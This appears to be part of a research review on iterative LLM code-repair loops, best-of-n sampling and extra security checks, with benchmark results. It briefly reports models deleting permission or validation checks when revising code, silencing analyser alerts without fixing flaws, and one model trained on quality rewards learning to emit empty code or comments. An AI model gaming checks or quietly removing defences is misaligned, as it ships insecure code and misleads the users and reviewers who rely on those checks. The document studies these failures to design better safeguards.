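| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0 | 2.1 | 58,216 |

With the Semgrep gate, no series ended with more serious alerts than it started with, because the gate prevents this. But 20.8 per cent of series had hidden damage, compared with 12.5 per cent when there was no check.

The gate can miss this damage because a deleted check usually leaves no code for a rule to match. Suppose a program contains this function:

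```python
def delete_account(user, account):
    if not user.is_admin:
        raise PermissionError
    database.remove(account)
```

If a model deletes the two middle lines to simplify the function, any user can delete any account. A test would catch the change only if it tried to delete an account as an ordinary user.

In one of the real cases, a request for simpler code led the model to delete a function that validated user input. The database queries still kept the input separate from the SQL, so neither Semgrep nor CodeQL raised an alert. In another, the model responded to a request for an administrator shortcut by adding a way around the permission check. In a third, it replaced specific error handling with an empty `except` block, which hides failures. A second analyser might have caught this, since Bandit has a low-severity rule for the usual form of that pattern.

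This explains why the gate failed to prevent hidden damage, but not why the damage increased. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a passed scan as proof of safety and attempt larger changes, but in their data the models changed about as much code with the gate as without it. The increase could also be chance. Hidden damage occurred in 12 of 96 series without the gate and 20 of 96 with it. By a simple significance test, a gap that large would appear more than one time in ten between two equally safe methods. The counts also depend on a language model's review, and people confirmed only the three cases above.

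Kadam cites this experiment and the one by Shukla and colleagues as evidence that a static gate does not prevent the harm from open-ended revision. That is a fair reading, but the evidence is too weak to show that a gate makes code less safe. The requests also differ from those in a repair loop. A prompt to fix one alert gives the model less reason to restructure a program than a prompt to simplify it or add features.

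SCAFFOLD-CEGIS lists the program's defences before each round. It looks for functions with names such as `validate_` or `sanitize_`, functions that stand between user input and a dangerous call, and lines that raise a permission error. It rejects a revision if an important defence disappears, a test fails, a new serious alert appears or too many lines change. It uses the reasons for past rejections in later prompts.

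Only 2 of 96 series ended with more hidden flaws, compared with 12 when the gate used tests and Semgrep. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the limit on changed lines or the lessons from rejected revisions may have contributed to it along with the list of defences. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system, they did not report the effect on hidden flaws. A drawback of the strict gate was that the system completed only 77 per cent of the requested changes.

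### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop revising a program once it passes its tests and raises no alerts. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, found that this was essential for small models with test feedback. Without the rule, every extra round broke more programs than it fixed. In a loop that stopped at the first program to pass, Llama 3.2 3B solved an average of 94.0 of HumanEval's 164 problems with up to three repairs, compared with 76.6 in one attempt.

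For programs that still have alerts, one or two security rounds bring most of the benefit. Datta and colleagues recommend running one round on every program, running more only on those that are still insecure, and stopping when the number of regressions approaches the number of repairs. Shukla and colleagues advise at most three rounds before a person reviews the code. Each extra round also uses a model call that could have generated a new draft.

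Agyekum and Santos also recommend three rounds. On average, 73.2 per cent of checks passed in the first draft, 83.1 per cent after three rounds, 83.4 per cent after four and 82.6 per cent after five. The drop is only weak evidence that the fifth round did harm, because descriptions that pass every check leave the loop, and the average for the rest can then fall even if none of them gets worse.

In that experiment the largest gain came in the second round, probably because the first round was often needed to fix invalid files. A limit on security rounds should therefore count only the rounds after the program first works, as `m` does in the nested loop.

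A loop should also return its best version, which may not be its last. Agyekum and Santos point out that earlier work on Terraform repair reported the best result so far, which cannot fall and so hides regressions. Users get that result only if the loop saves the best version, as the ten-round loop of Blyth and colleagues did using its fitness score. Saving it also lets the loop continue after a regression. By the loose count, 36.6 per cent of the checks that had started to fail later passed again, usually in the next round.

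If the loop chooses the best version only by whether it passes the tests and how few alerts it triggers, it can choose one that has lost its permission check. The loop should therefore compare each revision with the first working version as well as the previous one, so that a defence lost in an early round still shows up later. It could list the deleted lines that reject input, check permissions or raise errors, and ask the model to restore or replace each one. Checking only that function names remain would not be enough, because a model can keep a function called `validate_user_input` but stop calling it.

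Agyekum and Santos propose something similar for Checkov, locking the checks that already pass and warning the model when one starts to fail, but they have not tested it. None of these experiments measured the functional-and-secure rate, so the best number of rounds for producing programs that both work and are secure is still unknown.

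## Is the loop better than drawing more samples?

A loop that writes a draft and repairs it three times uses four model calls. The same four calls could produce four separate drafts, one of which may be good even without feedback. For example, if each draft had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four would be 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97 per cent. An improvement over a single draft therefore does not prove that the feedback helped.

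A fairer comparison gives both methods the same call budget, meaning the number of model calls allowed per task. In best-of-n, the model writes n programs independently and a ranking rule picks one. The rule can use the same tests and the same analyser as the loop:

```
drafts  = n programs, each from model(task)
passing = the drafts that pass every visible test
if passing is empty: passing = drafts
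return the program in passing with the lowest weighted alert count
```

The loop passes the reports to the model, while best-of-n uses them only to choose among drafts. A new draft can take a different approach, such as using `tarfile` in the `archive` example. But if all four drafts call the shell, choosing among them can't remove the flaw. Passing the alert to the model might lead it to fix the code.

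False alarms usually do less harm in best-of-n than in the loop, because the model never revises code in response to them. A false alarm only lowers a good draft's rank, and another good draft may take its place. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes the general point that, with many candidates, a checker can still be useful if it rejects some correct ones, as long as the ones it accepts are reliable. A rule that flags something the task requires, such as the server address `0.0.0.0`, is an exception, because the ranking would then favour a draft with the wrong address unless a visible test caught it.

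### Four models at equal budgets

Olausson and colleagues found that repair based on failed tests did about as well as drawing new samples with the same compute. Kadam ran a similar comparison for a loop that uses feedback from static analysers, with Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models (31 and 26 billion parameters). The comparison covered budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls per task.

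The loop is modelled on that of Blyth and colleagues. It runs Pylint, Bandit and Safety, which checks a program's packages for known vulnerabilities. Each round sends the model at most three findings, with security findings first. The loop keeps a revision only if it passes the public tests, which are the examples in the task description, and has fewer findings. Best-of-n filters drafts with the same public tests and ranks them by weighted findings from the same analysers. Neither method uses the hidden tests.

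The table gives the results for one call and for four. "Reported issue" is the share of PythonSecurityEval programs in which the analyser SonarQube reports a security issue, so lower is better. SonarQube also takes in Bandit's reports, so this measure is partly circular. CWEval and BaxBench use tests and exploits, and their figures are functional-and-secure rates. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Measure | One call | Loop, four calls | Best-of-4 |
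|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reported issue | 42.67 | 13.79 | 31.23 |
| | CWEval | 74.85 | 79.89 | 78.17 |
| | BaxBench | 58.54 | 61.53 | 60.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Reported issue | 44.93 | 16.07 | 37.78 |
| | CWEval | 45.02 | 53.07 | 48.10 |
| | BaxBench | 26.38 | 30.47 | 34.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Reported issue | 44.77 | 15.42 | 35.62 |
| | CWEval | 49.48 | 56.32 | 55.42 |
| | BaxBench | 32.97 | 38.39 | 40.11 |
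| Gemma 4 26B | Reported issue | 48.67 | 16.45 | 38.28 |
| | CWEval | 47.28 | 52.70 | 50.38 |
| | BaxBench | 30.17 | 36.27 | 37.06 |

On reported issues, the loop did better than best-of-4 by 17 to 22 percentage points on every model. On CWEval and BaxBench, the two methods did not differ significantly on any model, as every 95 per cent interval for the difference included zero.

The loop looks better when compared with a single call. Kadam tested four models on four security measures, the three in the table plus the number of issues per thousand lines of code. The loop was significantly better than one call in 10 of these 16 comparisons. Eight were analyser counts, and the other two were the BaxBench results for the Gemma models. Best-of-4 was also significantly better than one call on BaxBench, for both Gemma models and gpt-oss.

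### Why the alerts fell so much further

If each draft by Opus had a 42.67 per cent chance of a reported issue regardless of the task, all four drafts would have one only about 3 per cent of the time. Yet 31.23 per cent of the programs chosen from four still had an issue. The ranking also weighs tests and style, so it does not always pick the draft with the fewest security findings, but that probably does not explain such a large gap. Opus probably makes the same choice in nearly every draft for certain tasks. Drawing more samples does little to fix this, whereas an alert shows the model what to change.

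Several things could explain why this advantage did not carry over to CWEval and BaxBench. Some repairs may have silenced an alert without removing the flaw, and some alerts may have concerned code that attackers could not exploit. The programming languages may also matter, because Pylint, Bandit and Safety check Python, while CWEval includes tasks in five languages and most of BaxBench's web frameworks use languages other than Python. The analysers may therefore have had little to report on much of both benchmarks, which would hide a benefit on Python tasks.

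The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. With 119 tasks, the interval on CWEval extends 5.4 to 8.5 points either side of the estimate. Kadam ran the same methods on nine more models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. On CWEval, the loop scored higher than best-of-4 with 11 of the 13 models, and its lead averaged about 3 points across all 13. This hints at a real advantage, but the 13 results aren't independent because the models all attempted the same tasks. The results on BaxBench, which has more tasks, don't support it, because the loop scored lower than best-of-4 with three of the four main models.

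The maintainability results followed a similar pattern to the security results. SonarQube found over 60 per cent fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines in the loop's programs than in single drafts. But Opus 5.5 rated the loop's programs lower for readability and maintainability than those from best-of-4 on all four models. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so on three.

### Earlier loops in the same setting

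Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Of the 29 that target security, 23 triggered fewer alerts in CyberSecEval's pattern-matching detector than best-of-n did, but only six produced code that was both functional and secure more often than best-of-n on CWEval. Only one of the 66, a method for writing modular code, was significantly better than best-of-n on the main measure of its target. About two such wins would be expected by chance.

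The 66 include new versions of three familiar loops: PromSec, the loop by Blyth and colleagues, and the loop by Dolcetti and colleagues. All figures are percentages except those for calls.

| Method | Calls per task | CWEval | Flagged on CyberSecEval | Correct on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1 | 47.85 | 32.59 | 93.83 |
| Best-of-n | 4.19 | 57.07 | 26.55 | 89.97 |
| Blyth and colleagues | 4.27 | 52.77 | 28.06 | 77.44 |
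| Dolcetti and colleagues | 5.02 | 54.28 | 23.64 | 86.41 |
| PromSec | 5.36 | 57.81 | 23.25 | 85.65 |

PromSec and the loop by Dolcetti and colleagues did significantly better than a single call on CWEval, but none of the three methods differed significantly from best-of-n. PromSec did far better here than in the comparison by Lunghi and colleagues. The original PromSec model is no longer available, so Kadam could not check the new version against a published result, and the two implementations may differ.

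### What the repairs cost in correctness

Correctness on HumanEval+ fell despite the gate on public tests. The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved with one call, with the loop and with best-of-4, in that order. The contests are 155 Codeforces problems, all set after 1 July 2026 and so after every model's training data ended. DeepSWE has 113 tasks in whole repositories. There, one "call" is a complete run of a coding agent, and the loop passes the analysers' findings from one run to the next.

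| Model | HumanEval+ | Contests | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.40 / 90.23 / 98.11 | 69.82 / 72.17 / 68.03 | 75.17 / 66.24 / 71.88 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.27 / 84.86 / 84.85 | 21.94 / 22.71 / 25.26 | 17.96 / 18.62 / 19.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.06 / 86.12 / 94.01 | 27.68 / 28.48 / 29.13 | 15.53 / 14.79 / 15.51 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.16 / 84.11 / 86.38 | 22.99 / 22.34 / 24.11 | 10.17 / 9.38 / 10.20 |

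The largest loss on HumanEval+ was 9.94 points, for Gemma 4 31B, and it grew to 13 points with a budget of 16 calls. On the contests, the loop made no significant difference to any model. The interval there is about 6 points either side, so a small loss could have gone undetected, but one as large as Gemma's should have shown up.

Kadam gives two possible explanations for the loss. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so the models may have memorised good answers, and any revision would tend to move the program away from them. Or the loss may be a ceiling effect, because a model that already solves 96 per cent of the tasks has many more correct programs to break than wrong ones to fix. The contest results don't show which explanation is right, because no model is close to the ceiling on them.

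Neither explanation depends on the alerts, and scores also fell without the loop. Gemma 4 31B scored 8 points lower on HumanEval+ when it was asked to plan the program before writing it, in a single call with no analyser. HumanEval's task descriptions also contain few examples, so passing them is weak evidence that a program is correct.

Opus 5.5's drop on DeepSWE, from 75.17 to 66.24 per cent, is harder to dismiss because it is significant, Opus's scores are not near the maximum, and the tasks became public about a month after the model's training data ended. But planning, self-criticism and retrieved advice also each lowered Opus's score by 6.7 to 8.1 points, so the analyser's findings may not be the cause. Sending an agent back to a finished solution with more instructions might be enough to make the solution worse.

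The loop solved fewer DeepSWE tasks than best-of-4 with all 13 models, by 3.3 points on average, though Opus's gap of 5.6 points is not significant. The gaps ranged from 0.1 points for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to 9.1 for Gemini 4 Argon. One result on newer function-level problems is significant. On LiveCodeBench problems published after gpt-oss's training data ended, that model solved 58.99 per cent with the loop and 66.76 per cent with best-of-4. A single call solved 61.61 per cent, so most of the difference came from best-of-4 improving on a single call.

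### The same signals as training rewards

If feedback helps a model only while it is in the prompt, it must be supplied again for each task. Training could make the improvement permanent, so that one call is enough. Kadam used the same tests and analysers to train the two Gemma models in three ways. The first used programs that passed their tests and had no findings. The second used pairs of passing programs, preferring the one with fewer findings. The third was reinforcement learning, with a reward that required a program to pass its tests and have no findings. Rewarding clean reports alone is risky. In an earlier experiment with a method called REAL, a model trained only for code quality learned to produce empty code or comments.

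Of the training methods, reinforcement learning reduced reported issues the most. With best-of-4 sampling, 27.66 per cent of programs from the trained 31B model and 28.89 per cent from the trained 26B model had a security issue. These figures are 8 and 9 percentage points lower than for best-of-4 without training, but well above the loop's 15 to 16 per cent. On CWEval and BaxBench, none of the trained versions differed significantly from the untrained models with the same sampling.

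With a single call, reinforcement learning raised Gemma 4 31B's CWEval score from 49.48 to 63.23 per cent, but Gemma 4 26B stayed at about 47 per cent. The 31B model's gain may not have needed training, because adding an instruction that named the desired quality raised its score to 60.85 per cent. All three trained versions of the 31B model also scored 7.7 to 10.6 points lower on HumanEval+ than the original with one call, although the contests again showed no significant loss. The call budgets exclude the training runs for both models, which cost 2,232 dollars.

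### Why more samples can make the choice worse

Best-of-n can select a bad program that passes the tests and the analyser. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) warns that repeated sampling has to account for this problem with unit tests.

Suppose each draft is correct with probability p, and the checks accept a correct draft with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. If best-of-N picks at random among the accepted drafts, and returns nothing when there are none, it returns a correct program with probability

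S = τp / (τp + f(1 − p)) × [1 − (1 − τp − f(1 − p))^N].

The first factor is the share of accepted drafts that are correct, and the second is the chance that the checks accept at least one draft. More samples raise only the second. For a hard task with p = 0.05, checks that accept every correct draft (τ = 1) and a false acceptance rate of f = 0.1, four drafts give a success rate of 16 per cent, close to the 19 per cent with perfect checks. Sixteen drafts give 32 per cent, compared with 56 per cent with perfect checks, and the success rate can't exceed 34.5 per cent however many drafts are sampled. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a general version of this pattern. The loss from false acceptances is at most N times their average rate, so imperfect checks matter little when there are few drafts but limit the success rate when there are many.

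Picking the draft with the fewest alerts can be worse than picking at random, and extra samples can lower the success rate further, if wrong drafts tend to have fewer alerts than correct ones. In an extreme example, 90 per cent of drafts are correct but have one harmless style warning, while the other 10 per cent are wrong but pass the visible tests and have no warnings. The success rate falls from 90 per cent with one draft to 66 per cent with best-of-4 and 19 per cent with best-of-16, because this method returns a correct program only if every draft is correct.

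Kadam observed a milder decline. Using best-of-n, Gemma 4 31B solved 96.06 per cent of HumanEval+ tasks with one call and 90.88 per cent with 16. On CWEval, its score rose from 49.48 per cent with one call to 55.42 with four, then fell to 46.68 with 16. Kadam suggests that a larger pool is more likely to contain a minimal program that passes the public examples and gives the analysers little to flag. The data do not confirm this, but they are consistent with it, as the programs that best-of-4 chose were 2 to 13 per cent shorter than single drafts.

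Which method does better on CWEval with 16 calls depends on the model. Opus scored 86.29 per cent using best-of-n and 74.48 per cent using the loop, while Gemma 4 31B scored 46.68 per cent using best-of-n and 63.44 per cent using the loop. Both differences are significant. A result at four calls is a poor guide to which method will do better at 16.

The harm done by accepting a wrong program also limits how many samples are worth drawing. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that the share of false acceptances on HumanEval+ rose with the number of attempts. Easy tasks yield a correct program early, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If a false acceptance does enough harm relative to the benefit of a correct program, the best number of samples can be zero. Accepting a program with an exploitable flaw may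 well do that much harm.

Better tests improve the best result either method can reach. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a model that searches for inputs to distinguish correct candidate programs from incorrect ones. In one contest problem, such an input exposed a wrong program that had passed the benchmark's whole test suite. This approach suits best-of-n, which already has several programs to compare. If two of them give different outputs for an input with only one correct output, at least one program is wrong.

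### When a loop is worth its calls

The case for the loop is clearest when a team must clear a particular analyser's alerts before releasing code. Best-of-4 sampling left 31 to 38 per cent of programs with a reported security issue, compared with 14 to 16 per cent for the loop. The team should still judge the security of its code by other means.

A loop also makes sense when every draft has the same flaw. Two or three drafts are enough for a rough check. If one of them passes the tests without an alert, it needs no repair. If they all raise the same alert, more drafts probably will too, so it is better to use the next call to send the alert to the model.

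Methods with the same limit on model calls can differ in compute and running time. A loop can stop as soon as the report is clean, and Kadam's iterative methods used on average about 60 per cent of the calls they were allowed, while best-of-n used all of them. But each repair prompt has to include the current program and its report, and repairs must run one after another, whereas independent drafts can run at the same time. Kadam did not match the number of tokens, so the results don't establish which method needs less compute for the same quality.

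A system can also split its budget between sampling and repair. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code generation, describes combining the two as a recent trend that makes systems more complex. With four calls, a simple version would draw three drafts, choose the best and use the last call to repair it only if an alert remains. If the repair fails a visible test, the system can return the unrepaired draft. Kadam's main experiment did not include this combination, so whether it beats drawing four drafts is unknown.

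A stronger model may be a better choice than either the loop or best-of-n. Opus 5.5 scored 74.85 per cent on CWEval with a single call, while none of the three open models exceeded 63.44 per cent with either method, even with 16 calls.

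## What can catch the flaws that a static analyser misses?

Neither a loop nor best-of-n can act on flaws that its checks miss, and static analysers cover some kinds of flaw much better than others. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, reviewed 246 static security analysers from papers published up to the end of 2024. Together, the analysers detect 161 types of weakness from the CWE list, but on average each detects fewer than three. Many look for injection, buffer overflows or leaks of sensitive data. Insecure design and wrong configuration get little attention, and only 24 of the papers mention access control as a security feature.

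Some of these gaps are hard to close with general rules. Suppose an online shop accepts an order for minus three lamps and pays the customer their price. Each line of the code may look harmless, and the behaviour is a flaw only because the shop requires quantities to be positive. A team could write a Semgrep or CodeQL rule for this, but nearly all the analysers in the survey rely on built-in checks. Analysers can also miss behaviour that depends on run time. In 21 papers, the researchers acknowledge that their analyser cannot handle features such as code that a program generates while it runs.

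Only 11.8 per cent of the papers report finding an exploitable vulnerability, and 18.3 per cent report one that developers confirmed or that received a CVE number. These figures probably understate what the analysers can find, because many researchers may not have tried to build an exploit. Only six of the analysers handle Python, so the survey is also a weak guide to tools such as Bandit.

Checks that run the program or reason about all its possible inputs can find some of the flaws that a static analyser's rules miss. Several of these checks also give the model an input that makes the program fail, which a static analyser's alert does not.

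### Symbolic execution

KLEE's method of treating a program's inputs as unknowns is called symbolic execution. Imperial College London's *KLEE intro and demo* includes a function much like this one, with three lines in its body:

```c
int lookup(unsigned k) {
    int next[4] = {3, 1, 0, 4};
    k = k % 4;
    return next[next[k]];
}
```

The function looks up an entry in a list and uses it as the position of another entry. To check it, a programmer writes a harness, a small program that marks `k` as unknown and calls the function. KLEE then works through the code:

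1. At the start, `k` can have any value. After the line `k = k % 4`, it can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3.
2. Before each array access, KLEE asks a constraint solver (a program that searches for values meeting given conditions) whether the position could lie outside the array.
3. The inner access, `next[k]`, is always safe, but it can return 3, 1, 0 or 4, and the array has no position 4.
4. The solver finds a value that leads there, such as `k = 3`, and KLEE saves it as a test input.

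An ordinary test with `k = 3` might miss the fault, because the program could read the neighbouring memory and return whatever number was there.

When an `if` statement depends on an unknown value, KLEE follows both branches. In KLEE's *Tutorial One*, a function that returns the sign of a number has three paths, and KLEE generates one input for each. Following both branches helps KLEE reach rare cases, such as a file in Imperial's demonstration that made a small image viewer divide by zero. Reaching the error required exact values in the file's first four bytes, which a random file would match about once in 4.3 billion tries.

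The number of paths KLEE has to explore can double at every `if`, so 30 in a row can produce more than a billion. KLEE therefore needs a time limit, and a program may still contain errors even if KLEE finds none before reaching that limit.

Writing harnesses is the other main burden, since a large program needs one that builds valid data structures and replaces calls to outside code. Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, had GPT-5 write harnesses for CodeQL alerts in ten existing C and C++ projects. The model received compiler errors and KLEE's results for up to 60 turns per alert, and each KLEE run could last up to five minutes. KLEE reported errors for 1,345 of the 87,385 alerts. The researchers replayed KLEE's inputs on the unmodified code with a memory checker and confirmed 379 distinct flaws.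 A Claude Code agent with Opus 4.6, working without KLEE, found 12 flaws that passed the same check.

Shafiuzzaman and colleagues count all the unconfirmed alerts, 99.6 per cent of the total, as false positives. This is too harsh, because fewer than half of the harnesses compiled, and none did for OpenSSL. The run used 2.29 billion tokens, 37 per cent of them on three projects where it confirmed no alerts. Two of these, OpenSSL and curl, need several set-up calls in the right order before a function can run.

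More than two-thirds of the errors KLEE reported did not reproduce on the real code. A repair loop should replay each input on that code first, or it may prompt the model to fix a fault that exists only in the harness. In the nested design, KLEE fits best after the tests and the analyser, because it is slow and needs code that compiles. Sriram and colleagues ran it only on the final program, but a loop could add each confirmed input to the visible tests, so that the inner loop repairs the fault and the gate prevents it from returning.

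### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs, often made by randomly changing a few valid ones, and records which inputs make it crash. *AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024) adds a fuzzer to a loop in which GPT-4o writes Python code. GPT-4o first reviews the code for weaknesses, with up to four rounds of revision. It then proposes starting inputs for the fuzzer, which changes them for 150 iterations, for example by shuffling the characters of a string. The code runs with a six-second limit. After a crash, the model receives the input and the error, and the fuzzer tries the revised code on the same input.

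On the 121 tasks of SecurityEval, Bandit flagged 59 of GPT-4o's programs without the loop and 44 with it. Fuzzing can explain only a small part of this improvement. The fuzzer processed 65 programs and found crashes in five, all of which the model fixed. Missing or incompatible packages and restricted permissions hindered the fuzzing.

Crashes are also a poor guide to security in Python. `count_lines` has an injection flaw but returns the right answer without crashing. A function that raises an exception when given `../../etc/passwd` may be behaving correctly, but a simple fuzzer records a crash. Crashes are more informative in C because they often come from memory errors, and a memory checker can expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

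Random changes rarely produce inputs that meet several exact conditions. In the experiment with KLEE, a fuzzer that started from KLEE's inputs reproduced 251 of 421 confirmed crashes. Most of the remaining crashes required several fields of a data structure to have precise values.

### Security tests written by the model

A test can check for any behaviour its author thinks of, including a missing permission check like the one in `delete_account`. SecAwareCoder, which Wang, Cao and colleagues describe in *Toward Secure Code Generation*, has the model write its own security tests.

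In SecAwareCoder, before writing any code, the model outlines a solution and lists where hostile input could do harm, with a CWE number and a defence for each threat. It uses this list to write the program and two kinds of test, one with benign inputs and one with hostile inputs. For a task that involved evaluating arithmetic expressions, a benign test could check that `2+3` gives 5, and the hostile test checked that `2a+3` raises an error. The model then has up to two rounds of repair, using a report that separates benign-test failures from hostile-test failures. If `2+3` fails after a security edit, the new check is probably too strict, whereas if `2a+3` is accepted, the check is too loose.

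Wang and colleagues tested SecAwareCoder on the 255 Python tasks of CodeSecEval, using the benchmark's own tests to judge the final programs. They compared it with a single answer, an answer after step-by-step reasoning, and AutoSafeCoder. The table shows the percentage of programs that were both functional and secure.

| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen-Coder-Plus | DeepSeek-Chat | Llama 3 8B | CodeLlama 7B |
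|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 22.4 | 12.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Reasoning first | 23.9 | 11.8 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| AutoSafeCoder | 9.3 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| SecAwareCoder | 28.6 | 18.8 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 2.7 |

SecAwareCoder did best with every model, but its lead over the next-best method was at most 5.9 points, or 15 tasks. It needs at least three model calls before any repair, and the study did not compare it with best-of-n sampling, so some of the lead may come from the extra calls.

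Most of the benefit depended on running the tests. Without the tests and repairs, GPT-5's rate fell to 16.9 per cent, worse than with a single answer, so the list of threats did not help by itself. With the tests and repairs but no list, the rate was 25.8 per cent. In SecGent, by contrast, the CWE descriptions brought most of their benefit in the first drafts.

In a second experiment, which is closer to what an outer loop does, GPT-5 had to repair an insecure program for each task. With SecAwareCoder, 25.5 per cent of the repaired programs worked and were secure, compared with 5.5 per cent in a single attempt without it.

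Surprisingly, AutoSafeCoder with GPT-5 lowered the share of programs that passed the security tests from 25.1 to 11.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that its feedback was noisy or did not suit the benchmark. One possible reason is that CodeSecEval's tests generally require a program to raise an exception on hostile input, while AutoSafeCoder treats exceptions as crashes to fix.

Some of the benchmark's tasks are also unfair. One task is to write a function named `getPickleData` that returns deserialised data, and the supplied code imports Python's `pickle` module. Yet the tests require the function to read JSON and reject pickle data, which a model could hardly guess. The task comes from the older part of the benchmark, where GPT-5 with SecAwareCoder solved 5.2 per cent of the tasks, compared with 47.9 per cent in the newer part. The overall rates therefore probably understate how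 often the models write sound code.

The same model writes the list of threats, the program and the tests, so a threat it overlooks may be missing from all three. A model that overlooks the `--remove-files` problem in `archive`, for example, will probably not test for it either. Feedback on the tests rarely helps with this. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), test-generation loops fix tests that do not compile, but not tests that run but miss a security flaw.

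A loop could do as CodeSecEval did and run the security tests on a deliberately insecure version of the program, then ask for better tests if that version passes. Having a different model write the tests might also help. Generated tests still need checking before the loop uses them to accept or reject code, since incorrect tests caused some of SecGent's repairs to break sound code.

### Formal verification

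Tests and fuzzers try only some inputs, whereas formal verification tries to prove that a program meets a specification for every allowed input. Frama-C does this for C, with specifications written as comments in the code. Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg (2024), in *VeCoGen*, give an example similar to this one:

```c
/*@ requires 0 <= x <= 1000 && 0 <= y <= 1000;
    requires \valid(total);
    assigns *total;
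    ensures *total == x + y; */
void add(int x, int y, int *total);
```

The `requires` lines state what must be true before the call, `assigns` lists the only memory the function may change, and `ensures` states the result. Frama-C turns the specification into logical goals and can add goals that rule out errors such as integer overflow. Automatic provers then try to prove these goals. If the function computed `x - y`, the provers could not prove the `ensures` goal, and a loop could send that goal back to the model.

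VeCoGen has GPT-3.5 write ten programs at a time and tries to prove them correct. If none can be proved, it picks one that passes the most tests and returns it to the model with the compiler errors or unproved goals, for up to ten rounds. It solved nine of 15 short contest problems with its first drafts and 13 after feedback. Sampling 100 programs per problem without feedback solved 12, so here too repair had little advantage over sampling.

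Provers have time limits and can fail on correct code, so an unproved goal does not always mean that the program is wrong. Loops make proofs harder because they usually need an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues left out problems involving loops partly for this reason. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes how Frama-C splits such a proof into three goals: the invariant holds at the start, each pass preserves it, and it implies the required result. Frama-C reports on each goal separately, so the feedback to the model can show which one failed.

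The specification also has to be right. The VeCoGen team limited its experiment to problems that an expert could specify within three hours, and a second expert checked each specification. In *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang et al., 2025), the model instead wrote both the program and the specification, and Frama-C verified up to 90.4 per cent of the results. However, the search ends as soon as a proof succeeds, and a specification that omits requirements is easier to satisfy. If the specification for `delete_account` does not mention administrators, Frama-C could verify a version that lets anyone delete an account.

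### Which check to add

| Check | What it can detect | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic execution with KLEE | Memory errors, division by zero and failed assertions, even on rare paths | C code that compiles, a harness and a time limit | An input that triggers the error |
| Fuzzing | Crashes, and hidden memory errors if a memory checker is running | Code that runs, and usually some starting inputs | The input and the error |
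| Generated security tests | Any flaw the author thinks to test, including missing permission checks | A list of likely threats and a way to check the tests | A failed test, marked as benign or hostile |
| Formal verification with Frama-C | Any violation of the specification | A correct specification, and invariants for loops | The goals it could not prove |

Security tests are probably the best thing to add first for most generated code. They can cover authorisation and business rules without a formal specification, and a loop can run them alongside the visible tests after every edit. Fuzzing and KLEE are most useful for C code that reads files or network data from outside. Formal verification suits small functions where a mistake would be serious enough to justify writing a specification.

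All four checks usually run on the code outside its real environment, so they can miss a faulty configuration, just as the unit tests missed the wrong server address.

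## Does the design work for coding agents in whole repositories?

The evidence is encouraging for ordinary static-analysis alerts, but there is little of it for security. One agent working in whole repositories resolved most of the alerts it received with repairs that passed a build, a scan and the project's tests, but few of those alerts concerned security. On tasks built from real vulnerabilities, recent models still produce working but insecure code about four times in ten. Feedback from simulated attacks has raised the share of functional and secure solutions by only 3 to 5 percentage points. No published experiment appears to have given agents a static analyser in whole repositories and then judged their code with independent security tests.

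### What changes in a repository

In the nested loop, a controlling program decides when to compile, test and scan. An agent usually makes these choices itself, and it may stop as soon as the functional tests pass. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B on tasks for which both wrote working code. Qwen's code was less often secure, and Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for the task's unstated security requirements. But testing alone may not help much. Among Sol's working solutions, adding a relevant defence correlated more strongly with passing the security tests (r = 0.47) than testing for the relevant flaw did (r = 0.20).

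A repository also has alerts that predate the agent's edit. Joos and colleagues scanned 132 Java projects with SonarQube and found 95,083 alerts, about 720 per project. An agent could add a command injection, delete two unused variables and still lower the total, so the gate has to compare the alerts from before and after the edit and reject any new ones.

*SWE-chat* (2026) runs Semgrep before and after real commits, the saved changes in a project's history, and counts only new findings in the files each commit changed. Commits from vibe coding, in which users describe what they want and leave the code to an agent, added 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written only by people. The two groups may have worked on different kinds of code, and a Semgrep finding is not always a flaw.

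Reporting alerts only from changed files keeps the report short, but it can hide a flaw that crosses files. Suppose one file of a website checks the pattern a user types, and another contains the `archive` function with its shell call. If an agent deletes the check, CodeQL may raise a new alert at the shell call, in a file the agent never touched. A loop should therefore keep every alert that is new to the repository.

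Some flaws that span several files need a reviewer other than a static analyser. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compares the analyser Snyk Code with security reviews by AI agents, using vulnerabilities that an outside attacker could reach. The agents found cross-file and logic flaws that the analyser missed, and the analyser found flaws that none of the agents did. Snyk has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the analyser, but the result is consistent with the gaps in other analysers.

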